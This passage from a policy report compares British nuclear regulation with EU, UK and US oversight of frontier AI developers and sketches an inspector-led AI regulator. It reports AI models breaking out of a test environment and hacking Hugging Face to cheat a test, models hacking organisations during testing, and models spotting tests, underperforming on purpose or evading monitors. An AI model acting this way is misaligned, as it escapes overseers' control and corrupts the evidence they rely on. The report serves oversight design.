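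The taskforce found no clear answer on which department should oversee ONR and made no recommendation, but the government moved ONR to the energy department.

### Lead regulator, Commission and merger

A nuclear developer may need permission from ONR, an environmental regulator, planning authorities and others, and any of them can delay the project. Since March 2026 ONR has been the lead regulator for major nuclear projects that involve several regulators. Developers can use ONR as a single point of contact, and it coordinates a group of six regulators that it calls the "super six". The group first met in early 2026 and chose priority projects.

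This should help when two regulators ask for the same information or give conflicting advice. But until parliament changes the law, ONR has no general power to overrule the others. If ONR wants a larger cooling-water intake for safety and the Environment Agency wants a smaller one to protect fish, the two still have to agree.

The taskforce designed the Commission for Nuclear Regulation to break such deadlocks. It would have five full-time members. The chief nuclear inspector would preside, and a deputy would take over in cases of conflict. The prime minister would appoint the independent members. The Commission could hold public hearings and define acceptable levels of risk. It could also direct how a regulator handles an application if a developer or regulator asked it to. ONR would keep responsibility for day-to-day regulation and enforcement at existing civil plants.

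Public hearings would let outsiders hear both sides of a dispute like the one over Hinkley Point C's backup system. But the Commission could become one more body that developers have to satisfy. The government's narrower version reduces that risk, but it might not help when all the regulators agree on an excessive requirement.

The government will also merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR, and has promised final plans by autumn 2026. The defence regulator has no legal enforcement powers, and companies on some sites answer to both regulators for the same equipment. ONR could offer it specialists in subjects such as earthquakes and digital control systems. The government plans a firewall to protect military secrets, which will limit how freely the two groups can share what they learn.

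### Progress by late 2026

In September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or intended to change to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR also issued its new policy on good practice that month. Its revised assessment principles are due in December, and it is still working out a new way to charge companies.

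Government departments have moved more slowly. On 30 September Wangmo reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, which found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some promised decisions, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. The taskforce had wanted 22 recommendations finished by the end of September, so the reforms were well behind its timetable. Comparing the 10 with all 47 overstates the delay, however, because 17 were not due until the end of 2027.

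The definitions are late, so ONR may have to revise its new principles soon after publishing them, and designers of new reactors will have to guess the final standard.

Ministers have also asked for a change in culture. In an open letter, the chancellor told regulators and companies to tackle excessive risk aversion and people's reluctance to challenge established habits. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) describes the reply of 12 November as industry and regulators' first joint response to the call. The taskforce had wanted more tension between the two, so that companies would defend their designs and inspectors would test the arguments. A joint letter makes that tension harder for the public to see.

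The government still aims to finish by the end of 2027, but *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in late November that delays remained a concern. The government also wants to quadruple nuclear capacity to 24 gigawatts by 2050, which would give ONR many more safety cases to assess while its rules are changing.

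## How governments examine AI developers' safety claims today

A company needs ONR's permission to start up a new reactor. In the European Union, Britain and the United States, developers of frontier AI models generally decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Several public bodies, with very different powers, now read or test the evidence behind those decisions. The table gives the American state laws as passed.

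| Public body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop a release? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to the model | Only in response to a suspected breach or serious risk | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Mainly reports that the law specifies | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
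| New York's new AI office and attorney general (from January 2027) | Mainly reports that the law specifies | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

### What developers send to the EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

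A developer can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, or find another way to comply. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), those who sign must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model they release. Among other things, it has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
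- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out in each test;
- the known limitations of the safety measures.

The samples help a reader check what a test result means. A model that fails a hacking test in all 50 attempts may be bad at hacking, or its tools may have been broken. If the tools failed in half of the attempts, five random samples would almost certainly include at least one of those attempts. If they failed in only a tenth, the chance is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but its staff would first have to suspect a problem.

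The developer must submit the report by the time it releases the model, but does not have to wait for a reply. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify the release but need not include the test results. Millions of people could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence that it is safe.

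The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as an accident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's main powers are to request documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the limit on fines is 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

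The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for testing a model. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, a developer could learn which questions the Commission asks and train the next model to answer them well.

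The Commission may hire independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is both initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

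These are strong powers, but the Commission has to find a reason to use them. A release goes ahead even if the Commission's staff have not finished reading the Model Report. A recall would also be much less effective for a model whose weights people have already downloaded than for one that runs on the developer's computers.

### How many people do the work?

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but most do not work on the safety of advanced models. Before enforcement began, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that over 40 worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July, Stan (2026) put the figure at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

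A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also said the Commission urgently needed to change how it recruits technical experts.

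Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many developers they supervise. The drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would mean roughly three to eight members of the safety unit per company. But they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

The European Commission also has outside help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with AI companies can report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel.

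### The first test of the EU's powers

The new powers arrived just after a serious failure in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test they were taking. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

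The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, said in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the riskiest models had to answer extra questions.

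It is unclear how far the Act covers what happened to Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times noted in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. Developers who sign the code promise to assess risks during development, so the gap may be narrower for them. But some models may be most dangerous before release, and the AI Office's clearest powers begin at release.

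In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In an open letter, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to follow its questions with its own tests and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

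A developer can also set itself an easy test and report every result honestly. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose what they decided but would not be told what to decide. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

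### Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests models but has no regulation to enforce. Developers give it access voluntarily. Even so, the EU code's drafters held it up as an example because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute approached candidates directly, paid more than government usually does and made decisions quickly.

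The EU's experience before August shows that a government relying on voluntary access may not get to examine the model it is most worried about. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the AI Office had not gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, despite talks with the company (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

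The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in a similar position to the British institute. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute, and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Its experts can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to block the release.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so these disclosures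 partly cover the period before release.

Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own plan, but a company that follows a weak plan is much harder to punish.

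New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the version that the governor agreed with legislators in December 2025, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The legislature's original bill would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, which would have given the state a direct reason to challenge a developer's decision. The agreed version dropped that ban.

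### A safety case for an AI model

The British institute has also helped work out what a safety case for AI would look like. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them from the institute, set out an "inability" argument that a model's hacking abilities do not make it unsafe to release because they are too weak to cause serious harm.

The argument has four steps. The developer describes who might use the model to attack whom, and how. It then designs tests that stand in for the difficult parts of such an attack, decides how to run them, and connects the results to the main claim. An invented example might run as follows:

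- **Claim:** the model will not enable a small criminal group to shut down a hospital's computers.
- **Argument:** the group would have to break into the network, spread through it and lock the files. The model cannot complete an easier version of this attack, so it could not complete a real one.
- **Evidence:** the model made 40 attempts on an imitation hospital network and failed every time. The testers gave it good hacking tools and used a version that does not refuse harmful requests.

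A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average would have about a 67% chance of failing all 40 attempts in the test (0.99⁴⁰), so the test would probably miss the danger. A criminal who could run the model 200 times would have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The developer would need many more attempts, or evidence that the model is not close to succeeding.

An assessor could also ask whether the imitation network was really easier to attack than a hospital's. The model might have recognised the test and done badly on purpose. The criminals might not need the model to carry out the whole attack if it can write an e-mail that tricks a nurse into revealing a password. Somebody could also release better hacking tools a month later, and the results would no longer show what the model can do.

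Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined this template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They pointed out that a developer can seldom establish a claim like "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk" with certainty, so a safety case also has to explain how confident the reader should be in the claim.

Some developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of serious hacking. OpenAI could hardly make that argument after two of its models broke into Hugging Face. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent people from misusing the models and prevent the models from acting on their own.

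In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show how a developer could argue that its safeguards limit misuse. Their hypothetical developer hires experts to try to get round the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. If attackers find a quicker method after release, the developer updates the estimate and responds.

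This kind of argument is harder to check because testers can count failed attacks on an imitation network, but nobody can easily measure how many criminals would give up after 60 hours of trying. The argument also covers only misuse by people. The July incidents involved no criminal user, so a developer would need a separate argument about what its models might do on their own.

### Risk reports and an outside review

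The Model Report is close to a safety case, because the developer has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. Outsiders may see only part of the report, because the code lets developers send it through a secure channel. Outsiders can learn more from the risk reports that some developers publish.

Anthropic published one of the first such reports in October 2025, a pilot on the risk of sabotage by the models it had deployed that summer. The company asked whether a model might pursue aims of its own, for example by undermining safety research or escaping the company's control. It concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

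Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report, and published the review alongside it. METR agreed with the overall assessment of the risk but disagreed with parts of the argument for it. Any errors in the reasoning need to be found before the developer moves on to a stronger model, because the same reasoning could then lead to a wrong conclusion, even if the conclusion about the current model is right.

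METR's review was more useful than an unsupported assurance from Anthropic, and the company deserves credit for publishing the disagreements. But METR took part at Anthropic's invitation and had no power to demand more evidence or delay a model. The EU code makes outside evaluation more routine. A developer has to attach any available reports from its independent evaluators and explain why it chose them, or justify having used none. Under the code, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

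### Agreed limits on capability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it for any model on the same text, without designing a new test for every skill.

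Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then train the model to become a much better hacker, without having to show that its safeguards were adequate.

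Even a perfect measure would only determine when a developer has to make its safety case. Someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and developers who judged their own safeguards or one another's would have a commercial interest in the answer.

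## What the inspector-led model would require of an AI regulator

To judge AI developers as ONR judges nuclear licensees, a regulator would need published principles, specialist inspectors, access to evidence, hold points, a range of sanctions and a law that makes developers wait for permission. None of the EU, British or American bodies has all of these. Some of these requirements would carry over from nuclear and offshore safety with little change, but others would be harder to apply because models change quickly, may behave differently when tested, and come from a few companies that employ many of the experts.

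### A legal bar on going ahead

An AI law on this model would forbid a developer to take certain steps until the regulator agreed. The developer would have to prove its case, and the regulator could refuse simply because the evidence was incomplete. By contrast, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An inconclusive evaluation would give the government no grounds to act.

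The law would also have to define who needs a licence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends regulating the company rather than the model, because developers change their models almost weekly and any technical definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. Ball opposes a central regulator, but the advice would suit such a regulator well, since a company also holds a nuclear site licence, which covers everything it does on the site.

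A government could introduce the requirement in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs. Later, they might have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. These runs are long, expensive and planned well ahead, so an early assessment should add little work.

Competition from abroad is a harder problem for AI than for nuclear power. An AI developer that waits three months for permission may lose its customers to a foreign rival, whereas a new reactor in France does not make a British one obsolete. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can slow its own work but not that of other companies. A national law would solve this problem among companies in the same country, because none could gain by skipping the assessment,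 but it would not bind a laboratory that works and sells elsewhere. A government could limit the harm to its own developers by requiring permission only for a few steps that would be hard to reverse.

### Principles without settled good practice

Inspectors need published principles, so that developers know what they must show and outsiders can judge the inspectors. The United States has not started well. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

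A regulator could write useful principles now. One might be that a developer should show that its tests would have revealed a danger if one existed. Another might be that the developer should name in advance the observations that would invalidate its safety case.

Relevant good practice is much scarcer in AI. An ONR inspector can compare a crane with other cranes, but developers have had only a few years to work out how to contain an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own). A method that worked on last year's models may also fail on this year's. ONR had the same difficulty at Hunterston B, where it permitted operation for only a few months at a time. That station was unusual, but an AI regulator would face the difficulty in nearly every case.

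Inspectors can still ask many questions that don't depend on AI practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people used methods from older safety-critical industries to examine Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", said which of its staff would use the model and for what, or explained how long the argument would remain valid. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model.

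The reviewers also challenged a central claim, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. They cited two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software installation cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A model with access to similar systems might do similar damage by mistake.

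A regulator that inspects every developer can also build up knowledge of good practice. Dallas notes that ONR's inspectors know what the whole industry does, while a single company may not realise that its standards have fallen behind. If one developer lets its agents reach only an approved list of websites, an inspector can ask another why it has no such list, without naming the first. The inspector would have to avoid turning one company's choice into a rule for all, the ratchet the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained about.

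The ALARP calculation is less useful because it depends on how likely an accident is. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. If the accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the safeguard's expected benefit is $100 million a year and the developer should pay for it. At 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is $1 million, a twentieth of the cost. Nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth. For deliberate misuse, the regulator could borrow ONR's security test and assess whether the safeguards are adequate against an attacker the government defines, such as three people with biology degrees and $50,000.

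### Ten technical disciplines

No single inspector could judge a whole AI safety case. The table shows one plausible way to divide the work.

| Discipline | A question the inspector might ask |
|---|---|
| Capability testing | Did the testers get the model to do its best? |
| Statistics and test design | How likely was the test to miss a rare failure? |
| Cyber misuse | Could a small group use the model to shut down a hospital? |
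| Biological and chemical misuse | Does the model supply steps that an amateur could not find elsewhere? |
| Safeguards | How long does an expert need to get round them? |
| Model alignment | Does the model cheat or deceive when it thinks nobody is checking? |
| Agent containment | What can an agent reach if it ignores its instructions? |
| Monitoring and response | Who reads the alarms, and how quickly? |
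| Information security | Could a thief, or the model itself, copy the weights? |
| Organisation and human factors | Can anyone inside the company stop a release? |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators cover at least three areas of developers' internal use of AI: how developers monitor their agents, how they restrict them, and whether the models are aligned. These areas correspond to three of the ten disciplines, and part of information security.

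As with a reactor, specialists can each approve their own part of the safety case and miss a mistake that involves several parts. An automatic monitor might wrongly flag 1 action in 1,000, which a monitoring specialist would consider good. If the developer's agents take a million actions a day, the monitor produces 1,000 false alarms daily. An organisation specialist might find a well-trained team that can read 200 alarms a day. Four in five go unread, and a real one may be among them. The regulator would need a lead inspector to look for problems like this, and developers would have to keep a list of the assumptions in each part of the case about the other parts.

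### Access to evidence and systems

To examine a narrow part of a safety case in depth, an inspector needs more than the developer's summary, including the original test records, the models themselves (with versions that have their safeguards removed), the logs of what AI agents did inside the company, and access to the staff who can explain them.

Private evaluators have shown that this is possible on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues explain that the investigators could not question the model involved or obtain data directly from the infrastructure. The investigators also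 had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry also used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for them. A regulator should have its own budget for computing, since a company under investigation could otherwise limit the inquiry by limiting what it pays for.

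Developers worry that inspectors will learn trade secrets, though ONR's security inspectors handle secrets at least as dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off the site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Having inspectors work in the developer's offices can be safer than sending sensitive files to someone else's computers.

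Companies may also withhold evidence because it is embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result. A regulator with the power to refuse permission would have a simpler remedy, because it could refuse until the company supplied the evidence.

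Evidence held abroad is harder to inspect. A British AI regulator would have to assess models whose weights, records and engineers are mostly in California, where its inspectors would have no legal powers. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, much as NOPSEMA controls foreign-built gas plants once they reach Australian waters. But a developer might give up a small market rather than grant access, and the American government might forbid it to share some evidence. A medium-sized country would do better to inspect jointly with others, as long as it still made its own decision.

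### When tests do not predict behaviour

Unlike an air tank, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in use.

A hypothetical model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 tasks it classifies as real. Testers give it 10,000 tasks. If it never detects a test, its chance of completing them all without a dangerous act is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If it detects 90% of the tests and behaves safely in those, only the other 1,000 tasks could expose the dangerous behaviour, and its chance of a perfect record is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In either case, if the model passed, the developer could truthfully report 10,000 tests without a failure.

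More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model recognises all of them. An inspector could instead compare the test records with logs of real use and investigate why the model behaves differently in the two. The developer could also replay real tasks inside a closed environment, because the model would find these harder to recognise as tests.

A cautious regulator would also want safeguards that work even if the tests are wrong, such as the UK EPR's non-computerised backup system. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a network that physically cannot reach the internet, or a separate system that cuts off the agent's access. These measures protect a developer's own tests and internal work better than they protect the public after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

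The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel examined the OpenAI incident and concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. An operator can often treat ten safe years at a plant as evidence about the eleventh, but a developer cannot assume that a year without accidents is much evidence about a model that is far better at hacking.

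The most serious weakness in the analogy is that AI inspectors may be unable to tell whether a test result means anything. They would then lack the confidence that ONR has in a well-tested steel vessel. They could refuse permission, which may stop useful and safe models, or allow limited use under close watch.

### Hold points for a model that keeps changing

An AI regulator, like ONR, would have reasons to set hold points early, because thousands of agents may be at work inside a company before it releases a model. It might set four:

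- **The start of a large training run.** Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so inspectors would examine security, the plans for testing during training, and the results that would make the developer stop.
- **Wide internal use.** The developer would show that it can contain and monitor its agents before it lets them write code or run experiments on their own.
- **Public release.** This would need the full safety case.
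- **Publication of the weights.** It should be separate from ordinary release, because the developer can never take the weights back.

The factors ONR uses to decide how closely to control a nuclear activity would also suit AI. They include the activity's hazard, complexity and novelty, the margins of safety and the company's record.

Developers keep changing a model after release. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that an update should prompt a reassessment. Fully assessing every weekly update would be impossible, so developers could classify their updates by importance to safety, as nuclear licensees do with design changes. New tools, long additional training and weaker safeguards would go in the top class, and a correction to the model's spelling would go in the lowest.

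The developer might misclassify an update, perhaps because it wants to avoid a delay. Suppose it makes 50 updates in a year, sends four to the regulator, and wrongly treats three of the other 46 as minor. An inspector who checks ten of those 46 at random has about a 53% chance of finding at least one of the three. Inspectors could improve that chance by choosing updates that changed the model's test scores.

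Better hacking tools can make even an unchanged model more dangerous, so the permission should expire after a few months, or earlier if the model scores above a stated threshold on a hacking test.

### Review that takes longer than release

A developer that releases a major model every 13 weeks and waits 12 weeks for permission would receive it about a week before its next model was ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check. Outsiders could then at least see early on if development time keeps shrinking and checking time does not.

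Inspectors could avoid much of the wait by following the model from the start of training. They could finish perhaps eight of the 12 weeks' work before the final version existed, leaving a wait of four weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for this reason, with a public report at least every quarter. ONR warns its inspectors that early involvement can compromise their independence and lead a company to think the inspectors have accepted a draft. An inspector who worked with the same engineers for a year would face both problems, so a different inspector should probably make the final recommendation.

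Repeat approvals could also be lighter, as they were for the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C. The regulator could reuse its assessment of a developer's offices, security and monitoring team, but not its assessment of the previous model's behaviour.

After that, the regulator can only check less or make the developer wait. If a company can build models faster than anyone can understand them, the legal bar is meant to make it wait, even though the company may call any wait a failure of regulation.

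### Enforcement in steps

An AI regulator would need sanctions stronger than a letter requesting changes but short of a ban. If a complete shutdown is the only sanction, inspectors will hesitate to use it, because a model may serve millions of people, as well as hospitals and banks that cannot replace it overnight. A reactor is easier to close because other power stations can usually make up the lost electricity.

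Software makes smaller steps easier. The regulator could order a developer to cut off its agents' internet access, restrict a dangerous function to approved customers, or return to the previous version of the model. Returning to the previous version resembles the Australian rule that the old safety case stays in force when NOPSEMA rejects a revision. A notice with a deadline would be enough for less urgent faults, such as an incomplete record of tests.

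None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded, so for those the regulator has to be strict beforehand.

Developers should also practise stopping their systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". An inspector could ask a company to withdraw an agent's permissions during a drill and time how long it takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops. This measure would suit a regulator whose hold points often make companies improve their work before anyone refuses it.

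### An illustrative staffing estimate

The following estimate is an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes eight developers, each with three major releases a year. Specialists in ten disciplines assess each release, and each discipline takes 40 inspector-days. The total is

8 × 3 × 10 × 40 = 9,600 inspector-days a year.

If an inspector spends 160 days a year on assessments, and the rest on training, visits and leave, the regulator needs 60 inspectors. Managers, lawyers, enforcement staff and researchers might bring the total to 120 people.

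The figure of 40 days is a guess informed by one real review. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly 80 days between them, on one kind of risk. They had little contact with the company and spent some of that time working out their method. Experienced inspectors might be faster, but they would have far more evidence to read.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

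| Input | Low | Middle | High | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 15 | 38 to 113 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 1 | 3 | 12 | 20 to 240 |
| Disciplines per assessment | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 to 90 |
| Inspector-days per discipline | 20 | 40 | 80 | 30 to 120 |

Doubling any input doubles the number of inspectors needed, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. That is the number of major releases, which depends largely on how the law defines "major". The regulator would need about 1,000 inspectors if every weekly update needed a full assessment, but only 32 if each developer had one full assessment a year and two lighter ones that each took 30% as much work.

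The estimate ranges from three inspectors with every input at its lowest to 1,350 with every input at its highest. A government should therefore decide what it wants to assess before deciding how many people to hire.

The workload would also exceed the yearly average at times, because developers often release models in response to one another. If half the year's 24 assessments arrived in one quarter, they would take 4,800 inspector-days, but 60 inspectors would have only 2,400 available in that time.

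Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, instead based their estimate on the number of public staff who audit other American industries, such as about 1,800 in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices. They scaled these figures to an AI industry then worth $25 billion a year, which gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds, but warned that their method was rough because an industry's revenue need not match its need for audits. Both methods suggest that the 40 or so people in the EU's AI safety unit would be too few to approve every major release, unless most assessments were light.

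### Paying for scarce experts

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and above $724,000 in some roles |

An expert at the top of the AI Office's pay range could more than double their salary by taking a job at the bottom of the companies' range. The companies also give their staff shares.

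The developers could easily afford these costs. Sixty inspectors at $350,000 each would cost $21 million a year, or about $2.6 million for each of eight developers if the regulator charged them as ONR does. Computing for 24 assessments, at $400,000 each, would add $9.6 million. It would be harder to persuade a government to pay inspectors more than ministers.

Higher pay would not create more experts. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, and cite research showing that the two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk. An inspector from this pool may understand a model well but fail to question assumptions that both groups share. The regulator could also recruit people from aviation, nuclear safety or security, who would need time to learn about AI but would be less likely to accept the field's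 habits. They could work in at least half of the ten disciplines.

### Licensed private verifiers

Many people who want outside checks on AI do not want a regulator of this kind. Ball argues that a central government body would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice both politically and practically. Ball thinks nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI, so the government should authorise several private bodies that compete on cost, method and technical standards. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

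*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case for private auditors with deep access to secret information. These auditors would end developers' practice of assessing their own work, and oversight would not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

American lawmakers have moved toward independent checks on AI developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed a law in September 2026 to designate independent verifiers, though it does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months by verifiers with a Commerce Department license.

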